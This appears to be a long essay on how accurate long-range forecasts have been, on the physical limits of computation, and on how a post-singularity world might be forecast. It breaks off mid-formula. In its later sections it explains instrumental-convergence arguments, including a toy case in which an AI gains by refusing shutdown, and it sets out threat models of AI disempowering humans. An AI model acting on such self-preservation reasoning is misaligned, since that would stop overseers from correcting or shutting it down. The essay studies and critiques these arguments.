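Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

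Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) obtained a far lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The forecasts they studied succeeded 38 to 39 per cent of the time when the event was due within ten years, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was due later.

Much of the gap may come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would succeed only if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any developed country had a fully tested system, a company offered one for sale, or someone was using one experimentally. A forecast could therefore count as entirely true even if no army ever bought the technology and it arrived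 ten years earlier than predicted.

The forecasters in the military study also disagreed with each other. The novel described an aircraft with a working electromagnetic gun, while another source predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry one. An average score would not have helped a general reading both in 2000 decide which to believe. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation. They did not count technologies that appeared without anyone in their sample predicting them, so failing to predict even a weapon that decided a war would not lower the score.

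### Accuracy by method and subject

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 per cent rule to a wider range of subjects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose documents published between 1964 and 2000 that it considered rigorous. Researchers extracted 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more, but could determine the outcomes of only 435. Of these, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded.

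| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Trend extrapolation did best, in line with the results for product costs. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so their low score may be due as much to that report as to the method of asking experts.

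Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method did better, but her test doesn't support this for expert opinion. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and a failure to show that experts did worse isn't evidence that they did better. The other four methods in the table did beat 21 per cent by more than chance would easily explain. Even so, Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find the 21 per cent figure convincing. It is based on the assumptions that a guesser picks dates evenly over 36 years and that events fall evenly over 59, and other assumptions would give a different figure.

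Forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and ten-year forecasts 34 per cent. These similar rates do not mean that distant events were as easy to date, because the 30 per cent rule allows a thirty-year forecast to be wrong by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. That finding covers only the forecasts that eventually came true, which were 236 of the 423 in the analysis. Among the expert forecasts that came true, events happened on average about six years earlier than predicted.

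Success rates also varied by subject. Population forecasts succeeded 41 per cent of the time, technology forecasts 37 per cent, and economic forecasts only 19 per cent (17 of 91).

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019 and later years. He later graded his own predictions for 2009, counting 78 per cent as entirely correct and only a few as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, asked volunteers to assess the book's predictions for 2009 independently. The volunteers judged about as many wrong as right.

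Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. He split the predictions into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent were rated true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers could not decide on the remaining 10 per cent or so.

Kurzweil did well on privacy, predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. He did badly on virtual reality, where he expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images sent straight to the eye. Some of his failed predictions may have been wrong only about timing, and some readers have suggested that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019.

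Kurzweil and the volunteers disagree partly because of how the predictions were counted. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the first exercise, pointed out that he and Kurzweil had divided the book into predictions differently. Suppose a paragraph makes four claims, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being right. If the claims are scored separately, the expected score is 70 per cent, but the chance that the whole paragraph is right is only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Ambiguous wording also affects the scoring. "Students learn from software" might mean all students, most students or a few, and a sympathetic reader will choose the meaning that came true.

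Even a successful forecast can be weak evidence for the theory behind it. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false that year, and seemed to come true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology made remote meetings possible, but the trend behind the forecast did not cause the sudden change.

### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

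Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of old forecasts that would show how far ahead people can predict, but could learn little from the ones he found. Many were too vague. For example, the 1964 RAND report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access", which the internet satisfied in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Mullins found that the report also predicted a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984, which her researchers assumed they had misunderstood because the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

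Other forecasts were clear. A 1980 report predicted that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But even a clear forecast may be impossible to check if no one kept the right statistics.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. When half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 95 per cent. A forecaster can also score well by predicting only the obvious, so a fair test needs a simple rival method that answers the same questions. Muehlhauser rarely found such a method. He also noted that hardly anyone had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

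The examples people cite are also a biased sample. Believers in long-range forecasting quote a few predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, and skeptics quote a few famous failures, but neither group has counted all the predictions people made.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for numerical probabilities on precise questions. Most of the forecasts covered a few years, but some from 1988 and 1997 covered up to 25. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these long-range forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, once the last came due in 2022.

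The questions were which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which would change their borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than educated non-specialists, but did no better on borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts, accuracy also declined faster as the forecasts got longer. How soon forecasts become useless therefore depends on the subject, which fits the idea of a prediction horizon.

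These results are tentative. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had too little time to think. The results also depend on a single course of history. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

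One calculation in the study shows what a careful long-range forecast assumes. If an event has a constant probability f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An annual risk of 1 per cent becomes 22 per cent over 25 years and 63 per cent over a century. People who ignore how risks accumulate might leave the figure at 1 per cent, and those who add up the annual risks would get 100 per cent for a century. The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays the same or changes in a known way. Someone who expects a singularity in year 10 has no reason to use the old annual risk for year 11.

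Kott and Perconti describe a smaller study that also covered social change. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care, predicting that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

### Forecasts of AI

Early AI researchers expected progress to come faster than it did. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, suggested that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's central problems in a summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not.

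*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) systematically examined predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many people have taken this to mean that expertise is worthless for predicting AI. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes their evidence that experts know no more than anyone else. It doesn't show that experts are accurate, since human-level AI had not arrived and so nobody could check their dates.

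Armstrong and Sotala also collected predictions about how AI would affect society. One was Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. This forecast is about the kind of world this literature studies, but it cannot be scored yet because its condition has not been met.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated progress instead. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo did it in less than two. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster can't correct for both overestimates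 and underestimates by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. Underestimating AI's test scores also doesn't mean underestimating its effect on society, because firms have adopted AI much more slowly than its scores have risen.

### The record covers only one kind of world

These records cover 1964 to 2022, when humans made all the important decisions and governments, companies and families worked in broadly familiar ways. The success rates measure how well people forecast under those conditions. None of the forecasts spans a change comparable to a singularity, so we can't use them to estimate how much accuracy would fall if the conditions changed.

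Even without a singularity, Mullins found some forecasts hard to score because they were about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer existed when she checked them. After a singularity, categories much more basic than countries might stop applying. The success of population forecasts, for example, depends on people being easy to count and taking years to grow up. Neither would be true if software minds could copy themselves in minutes.

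The high scores for technology are also weak evidence that forecasters could predict how people would live. Albright's experts and the Army's scientists mostly judged whether a device existed, not who owned it or how it changed politics. Economic forecasts, which are closer to those questions, were the least successful in Mullins's study.

### Farming and industry as earlier tests

A defender of long-range forecasting can reply that humanity has already been through two changes comparable in size to a singularity. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years after people took up farming, and about every 15 years after they developed modern industry. If people before those changes could have predicted what followed, a great transformation does not necessarily make the world after it unpredictable.

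No one recorded any forecasts before farming began, more than ten thousand years ago, so we can only ask what an intelligent hunter-gatherer could have worked out. If someone had told her that a small field would one day feed a family all year, she might have correctly reasoned that people would stay near their fields, live closer together and defend their stored grain from thieves. But she could hardly have predicted writing, taxes or measles.

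Farming also developed separately in several parts of the world, which gives a rough test of how predictable its effects were. When Spanish soldiers reached central Mexico in 1519, they found cities, kings, priests, markets and taxes, although the peoples of the two continents had been separated since before either had farms. A European who knew only that Mexico had productive farms and a dense population could have predicted most of this. But the same prediction would have failed in New Guinea, where people farmed for thousands of years without developing kings or cities. The European had also seen what farming did to his own continent. The hunter-gatherer had no such example to draw on, and neither does anyone forecasting the world after a singularity.

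Before the Industrial Revolution, Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published soon after his death in 1626, imagined flying machines, submarines, devices that carried sound over long distances, and a large state-supported research institute. But its island was still a kingdom where families gathered to honour their patriarch. Bacon was writing fiction, not a forecast, but he was much better at imagining inventions than how they would change society.

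Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply and keep most people poor. His argument described the previous few thousand years reasonably well. Over the next century, Britain's population more than tripled while ordinary people became better off. Malthus had found a real pattern just before it stopped holding, and he could not have foreseen the change from the earlier data.

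The Marquis de Condorcet, writing a few years before Malthus, did much better. He expected people to live longer, grow more food on less land and choose to have fewer children. He also expected the end of slavery, equal rights for women, and insurance for the old. He asked what people would do if they had more knowledge and freedom, instead of extending the past. But he also expected a world without tyrants, and he gave no dates. Nobody has scored a fair sample of eighteenth-century predictions, so we may remember Condorcet mainly because he turned out to be right.

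These cases refute the claim that no one can ever foresee anything beyond a great transformation. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could have identified the correct forecasts in advance, since a reader in 1798 had both Condorcet and Malthus to choose from. Both men could assume that people in the next century would still need food, have children and grow old. A forecaster who expects superintelligent machines to run the world can't assume any of this about the machines.

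## What physics and computation rule out

A forecaster can still reasonably assume that superintelligent machines will obey the laws of physics. A law that limits every physical process also limits technologies that nobody has invented yet. The forecaster can therefore rule out some futures without knowing how the machines in them would work.

### Nielsen's argument

In his 1998 comment, Nielsen used this reasoning against what he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", the view that forecasting is pointless because new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow. He replied that even if the premise is true, people still have to work out what the laws allow, and he thought they had only begun to do so.

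One of Nielsen's examples was the speed of light. Under Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Nobody has seen this happen, and Nielsen thought faster-than-light signals were very likely impossible.

Another was the no-cloning theorem, which two groups of physicists found in 1982. It rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives a combination of a parts 0 and b parts 1, it must produce

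a·(00) + b·(11)

but two true copies of the combination would be

a²·(00) + ab·(01) + ab·(10) + b²·(11)

These are different unless a or b is zero. The proof uses only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may find further limits on future machines without discovering new physics. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying ordinary software, because each bit of a program is definitely 0 or 1, so a world full of copied minds is still possible.

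### Signals and the size of a mind

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a civilisation surrounded the Sun with computers at the distance of the Earth's orbit, a message from one side to the other would take almost 17 minutes. To a mind that ran a million times as fast as a human brain, the delay would seem like 32 years.

The faster a mind thinks, the more signal delays limit its size. A signal takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain. A mind that thought a million times faster and kept the same proportion between thinking and signalling would have to fit within about three metres, because its signals couldn't travel faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a question sent there would take about eight and a half years to get an answer. This rules out a single government that debates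 and decides across several stars as quickly as people do in a room, but not distant colonies that all follow the same instructions.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for losing information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible starting states become one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states in this way. The difference between them must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat is

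E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, accepts that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics. This is reassuring for a forecaster because a machine that beat Landauer's bound would also break one of the best-tested laws in physics. Some critics, however, consider the restatement a weakness. Experiments have confirmed the principle directly, according to *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017).

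Landauer's bound can correct an estimate about a system that nobody has fully measured. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, checked an earlier upper estimate that living cells across the Earth transcribe up to 10³⁹ letters of DNA per second. Even if each letter took only about ten times Landauer's minimum energy, transcription at that rate would use a thousand times as much power as the Earth's surface absorbs from the Sun. The true rate must be far lower, and they put it below 10³⁰ to 10³² letters per second.

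The same reasoning applies to a civilisation that captures all the Sun's light. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so at 300 K it could pay for

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷

erasures a second. The electricity the world generates today, about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, could pay for about 1.2 × 10³³, though *Correlations and Work Statistics in Critical Quantum Systems* (2022) notes that present computers use many orders of magnitude more energy than the minimum.

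The solar figure is an upper limit. It would hold even if no one ever put a computer in space, so it isn't a forecast that anyone will come near it.

### Ways round Landauer's bound

The simplest way to get more erasures from the same energy is to run the computer colder, since the cost is proportional to T. But a colder surface radiates heat much more slowly, so it has to be larger. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works this out for a shell of machines around a star. If L is the star's power output and T* its surface temperature, the highest possible rate of erasure is

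r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy, or disorder, than the simple division assumes. The last factor accounts for the entropy that arrives with the starlight. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, so the ceiling from the simple division was slightly too low. Wright had left out the 4/3 in an earlier paper.

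Cooling the shell from 300 K to 30 K allows roughly ten times as many erasures, but its radius must grow a hundredfold and its area ten thousandfold. A message would then take about two days to cross it. Wright finds that if building material is scarce, the best design is generally small and hot. Someone who knew only Landauer's bound might instead expect advanced civilisations to build huge, cold computers.

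*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers a civilisation that saves its energy until the universe has cooled and each joule can erase more bits. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) argues that waiting is unnecessary, because a computer can move unwanted bits into any system that is still orderly, using up one bit of order for each unwanted bit, whatever the temperature outside. Both papers accept Landauer's principle but disagree about whether a civilisation would have any reason to wait.

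A more radical way to avoid the bound is to erase nothing. Changing 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 loses no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must produce. Bennett showed in 1973 that useful computation need not include steps that lose information, although Landauer had thought that most of it would unavoidably include many. Bennett's machine keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. In some designs of this kind, the heat produced per step falls towards zero as the machine runs more slowly.

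Even a reversible computer has to erase its mistakes. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong, the solar budget of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second would allow about 1.3 × 10⁵⁷ operations a second. Practical hardware is far from this. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI chips, rejects one company's reversible circuits because each needs a resonator 34 micrometres across, far too large for a dense chip.

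### Energy and speed

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in 2000, looked for a limit that would apply even to computers that erase nothing. A theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin states that a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a completely distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd counted each logical operation as one such change, which gives a maximum of

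2E / πħ

operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't help, because each one then runs proportionally more slowly. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The memory of a computer at the physical limits Lloyd calculated would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. To avoid overheating, the computer would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, and even then removing the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd emphasised that such limits may never be reached. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores about one bit per atom, he estimated 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

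Later work showed that Lloyd's limit needs further assumptions. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems whose state changes only slightly at each step. They can carry out any number of operations while passing through about three completely distinguishable states, so the ratio of speed to energy has no upper limit. The theorem behind Lloyd's limit is still correct, but it applies to changes between completely distinguishable states, and an operation doesn't have to make such a change. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also depends on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel.

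Landauer's bound began as a broader claim. In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer limited the claim to operations that lose information, and Bennett then showed how to compute without such operations. Forecasters should trust the underlying laws much more than any particular statement about what computers can't do.

### Problems that stay hard

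Some limits come from mathematics, which can show how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Nielsen gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a logic circuit, given a compressed description of it. The circuit can be exponentially larger than its description. Nielsen wrote that nobody could solve this problem efficiently, even with a quantum computer. This is proven for conventional computers and widely believed for quantum computers, though the standard theorems don't establish it for the latter.

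Suppose that solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ bit erasures. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, a year of the world's present electricity would be enough for n = 134. A year of the Sun's entire output would raise this to 181, and a billion years of it to 211. Building more computers would therefore not let a superintelligence solve much larger problems of this kind.

Intractability results concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, and a good approximation is often enough. For example, finding perfect play for chess on an n-by-n board is provably intractable, but computers beat every human at standard chess without playing perfectly.

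Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that no physical computer can correctly predict the behaviour of every physical system outside it. For example, if computer A tries to give the same answer as computer B, while B tries to give a different answer from A, they can't both succeed. So no ruler of the post-singularity world could be all-knowing, though a machine could still predict nearly everything people care about.

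### Exploratory engineering

Forecasters can use limits to work out what no machine can do, and exploratory engineering to show what some machine could do. Drexler, the main advocate of molecular nanotechnology, developed this second method. The engineer designs a device that today's factories can't build and uses known physics to check whether it would work. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* (2010) explains that the design leads to an understanding of what future factories could make, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

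Drexler's model was the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published his analysis of spaceflight in 1903. A rocket's final speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass once the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses. With hydrogen and oxygen as fuel, u is about 4.4, so m₀/m₁ must be about 8.5, and fuel must make up 88 per cent of the launch mass. That is difficult but possible. Someone could establish this in 1903 without knowing that the Soviet Union would exist, let alone that it would launch a satellite in 1957.

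Predicting a product is much harder, because the forecaster also has to be right about what it will cost, when it will arrive and whether people will want it. An exploratory engineer who had shown only that automated grocery stores could work would have been right, even though shoppers didn't want them.

A design doesn't have to be good to show that something is possible. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Wright quotes, used deliberately crude methods to argue that a civilisation could take planets apart and surround a star with the material. He called this "an existence proof for certain technological possibilities". The conclusion still holds if someone later finds a more elegant method. But a design on paper can fail because of something its author overlooked, and no one has yet demonstrated Drexler's assemblers.

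### How wide the bracket is

Let L be the performance of a design that exploratory engineering has shown to be possible, U the upper bound from physics, and M the best performance that anyone could ever achieve. Then

L ≤ M ≤ U

The gap to the physical limit depends greatly on what is measured. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, Drexler calculated that molecular manufacturing could produce computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. If each instruction erased a thousand bits, Landauer's bound at 300 K would allow only about 35 times that rate, but this limit does not apply to reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits.

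Drexler also described a compact computer that performs 10²¹ instructions a second, or about 10²⁴ bit operations on the same assumption. If it weighed a kilogram, Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter would be 10¹⁶ times higher, and his absolute limit more than 10²⁶ times higher. A range this wide is little help in planning.

What a civilisation actually does, A, can't exceed M, so it can't exceed U. But it may fall far below L, because people may never build a machine they could build. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records Drexler's First Law as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law," which would close this gap. That is a claim about history, and airliners are a counterexample, since they are no faster than in 1965. The law holds only if someone keeps wanting better performance and can pay for it.

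### Unknown physics and unknown wants

The upper bound could also be wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the physics of his time to argue that the Sun had probably not shone for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. He assumed that its heat came mainly from gravity as its material fell together, though he allowed for unknown sources of energy. His calculation was sound, but it left out nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about and which has kept the Sun shining for about 4.6 billion years.

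Some limits are more exposed to this danger than others. The second law of thermodynamics still held after physicists adopted relativity and quantum mechanics. Lloyd's most extreme case, a computer compressed into a black hole, depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have. The solar example limits only what one star can power, so a civilisation with another energy source could exceed it without breaking any physical law.

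Even a reliable physical limit doesn't settle the most important questions, such as what a civilisation would use its energy for. One civilisation might use the Sun's output to run a single vast mind, while another might use it to keep a trillion people comfortable, and neither would violate any law of physics. Dyson declined to discuss "questions of motivation" because he wanted to know only what was possible.

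Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had described were arguably not very interesting, and he doubted that his own method could forecast social, political and economic institutions. Twentieth-century science had shown how hard such institutions are to forecast even in existing societies, and he saw no reason to expect this to be easier in a world run by machines.

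## What goals, competition and lasting institutions suggest

Physical limits don't determine who will hold power after a singularity or what they will use it for. Some writers have tried to forecast this without first guessing which technology will arrive. They reason from premises that should hold in any case: powerful agents pursue goals, rivals compete, economic growth has sped up before, and some institutions outlive their founders.

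### The track hypothesis

In the chess example, the amateur could forecast the result only because she knew the machine's goal. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom tried to work out what goals a superintelligence would have. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values. He argued that it won't abandon them, because the urge to rebel and find a worthier purpose is at most a feature of human psychology.

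A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, an end state that many different starting points lead to. Here, that end state is a world with as much as possible of whatever the value favours. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on a track towards one of these end states, they would continue until they reached it. For example, if the creators cared only about pleasure, the superintelligence would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might equally well be devoted to making park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that.

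Even someone who knew the winning value might not know much about the later world. Bostrom admitted that it could be hard to work out which physical structure contains the most pleasure, and that we might be unable to imagine living there. The list of values may also be long, since most people care about several things. A creator choosing one or more of ten simple values would have 1,023 possible combinations, even before deciding how to weight them.

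A more serious problem is that an AI's creators may fail to give it the values they intend. Today's developers train a neural network instead of writing values into a program, and they have no reliable way to check what it has learned. In 1998 Bostrom thought creators would fail at this only through a serious mistake, but by 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, he treated giving a machine the intended values as a hard, unsolved problem. If it stays unsolved, we can't predict where the world is heading from the values that influential people hold.

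### Means that most goals share

Some forecasts about an AI system don't require knowing its final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. For example, a machine that makes park benches and one that cures diseases both need energy, and both will fail if someone switches them off. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of convergent instrumental goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

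Agents with compatible goals can become rivals when they need the same resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over the energy.

Keeping one's options open suits most goals. Suppose a machine can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then bring about any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it most prefers, refusing shutdown is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved more general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

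The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other means on the list. The assumption of random desires is also doubtful, because developers choose what to train for and could, for example, reward a machine for accepting shutdown.

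AI Impacts raises a different objection, that the argument works only for a coherent agent, one that consistently ranks outcomes and does whatever best achieves the top one. A system can tend to bring about a result in many circumstances without being coherent in this sense. A thermostat keeps a room warm but does nothing to protect its electricity supply. Defenders can reply that customers will pay for systems that overcome obstacles over weeks of work, and that such systems will have to be more coherent than a thermostat. This seems right, but a system could be coherent enough to run a factory without having goals for the world after its contract ends.

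Some critics say the argument proves too much, since people also have goals and most of them don't try to disempower everyone else. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* replies that the relevant comparison would be a unified human agent that pursued a goal and cared nothing for other people's freedom or welfare. If so, the forecast also depends on AI meeting these three conditions, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee any of them.

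Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to make one specific prediction, that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would travel 500 light years in a thousand years and reach roughly two million stars. If he is right, we would notice alien civilisations by what they had done to the stars. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that such civilisations exist but are too strange for us to interact with.

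An agent with a modest goal has little use for two million stars, but if there are many independent agents, only one has to want to expand for expansion to happen. If each of a hundred agents has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, and the expanders will end up with most of the territory. Expansion is therefore a fairly safe forecast for a world of many agents that can reach the stars. In a world with one ruler, it depends on what the ruler wants and whether it allows anyone else to leave.

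### Competition and *The Age of Em*

Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent, competing agents. If there were, he expected economics to predict some of their behaviour. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* makes extensive use of this method. He makes one assumption, that brain emulation makes human minds cheap to copy, and derives the rest from standard economics and other established theory.

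Suppose a skilled em can earn $60,000 a year and the computer that runs it costs $6,000 a year. Anyone who makes another copy gains $54,000 a year, so people keep making copies. As the supply of workers grows, the wage falls until it barely covers the $6,000, and it falls again whenever hardware gets cheaper. This is the Malthusian pattern of most of human history, except that a new adult worker takes minutes to produce instead of twenty years. Hanson concluded that there would be billions or even trillions of ems, mostly copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and that most would earn little more than they need to exist.

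The pace of growth follows from the same assumption. In a standard model, output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

If capital grows tenfold and labour doesn't grow, output rises only 2.5 times. If investors can buy workers as easily as machines, both grow tenfold and so does output. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had already distinguished slow growth, where people's impatience limits the rate of return, from fast growth, where only the world's wealth limits investment. In the book, Hanson guessed that an em economy might double about once a month. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but an investment that kept up with such an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

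These conclusions hold only if nobody limits the number of copies. A government could cap it, as governments now restrict immigration or license taxis, and wages would stay high. But almost every government would have to take part. Suppose a region with 1 per cent of the world economy allows free copying and doubles its output every month, while everyone else doubles theirs once a year. The region's output would overtake that of the rest of the world in a little over seven months. Competition would then favor the places with the fewest restrictions, unless the others were willing and able to stop them by force.

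AI is likely to arrive before emulation. If the cheap minds are AI systems of the present kind, Hanson's wage result still holds for any task that AI does as well as a person. Developers can copy a trained model almost for free, so if several companies offer equally good models, the price of the task falls towards the cost of the computing, and human wages for it have to fall too. But if a person still has to do part of the work, cheap AI may increase demand for that person. Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling depends on machines that can replace people in nearly everything, because any work left to humans would hold back the rest.

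Ems in Hanson's world also receive their own wages, however small, whereas today's AI systems are property, so any profit goes to their owners. "Population" also becomes hard to define when one model can hold a million conversations at once.

Hanson's results that depend on human psychology don't apply to AI. He could forecast how ems would make friends, fall in love, organise their firms and feel about being copied because he assumed that nobody could redesign an em's mind very much. But developers retrain AI models within months and can change their character each time. Hanson's method still works for AI, but it produces fewer conclusions.

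### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson has also forecast the pace of the later world without assuming any particular technology. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a model to estimates of total world output over two million years. He described history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, he used

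C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

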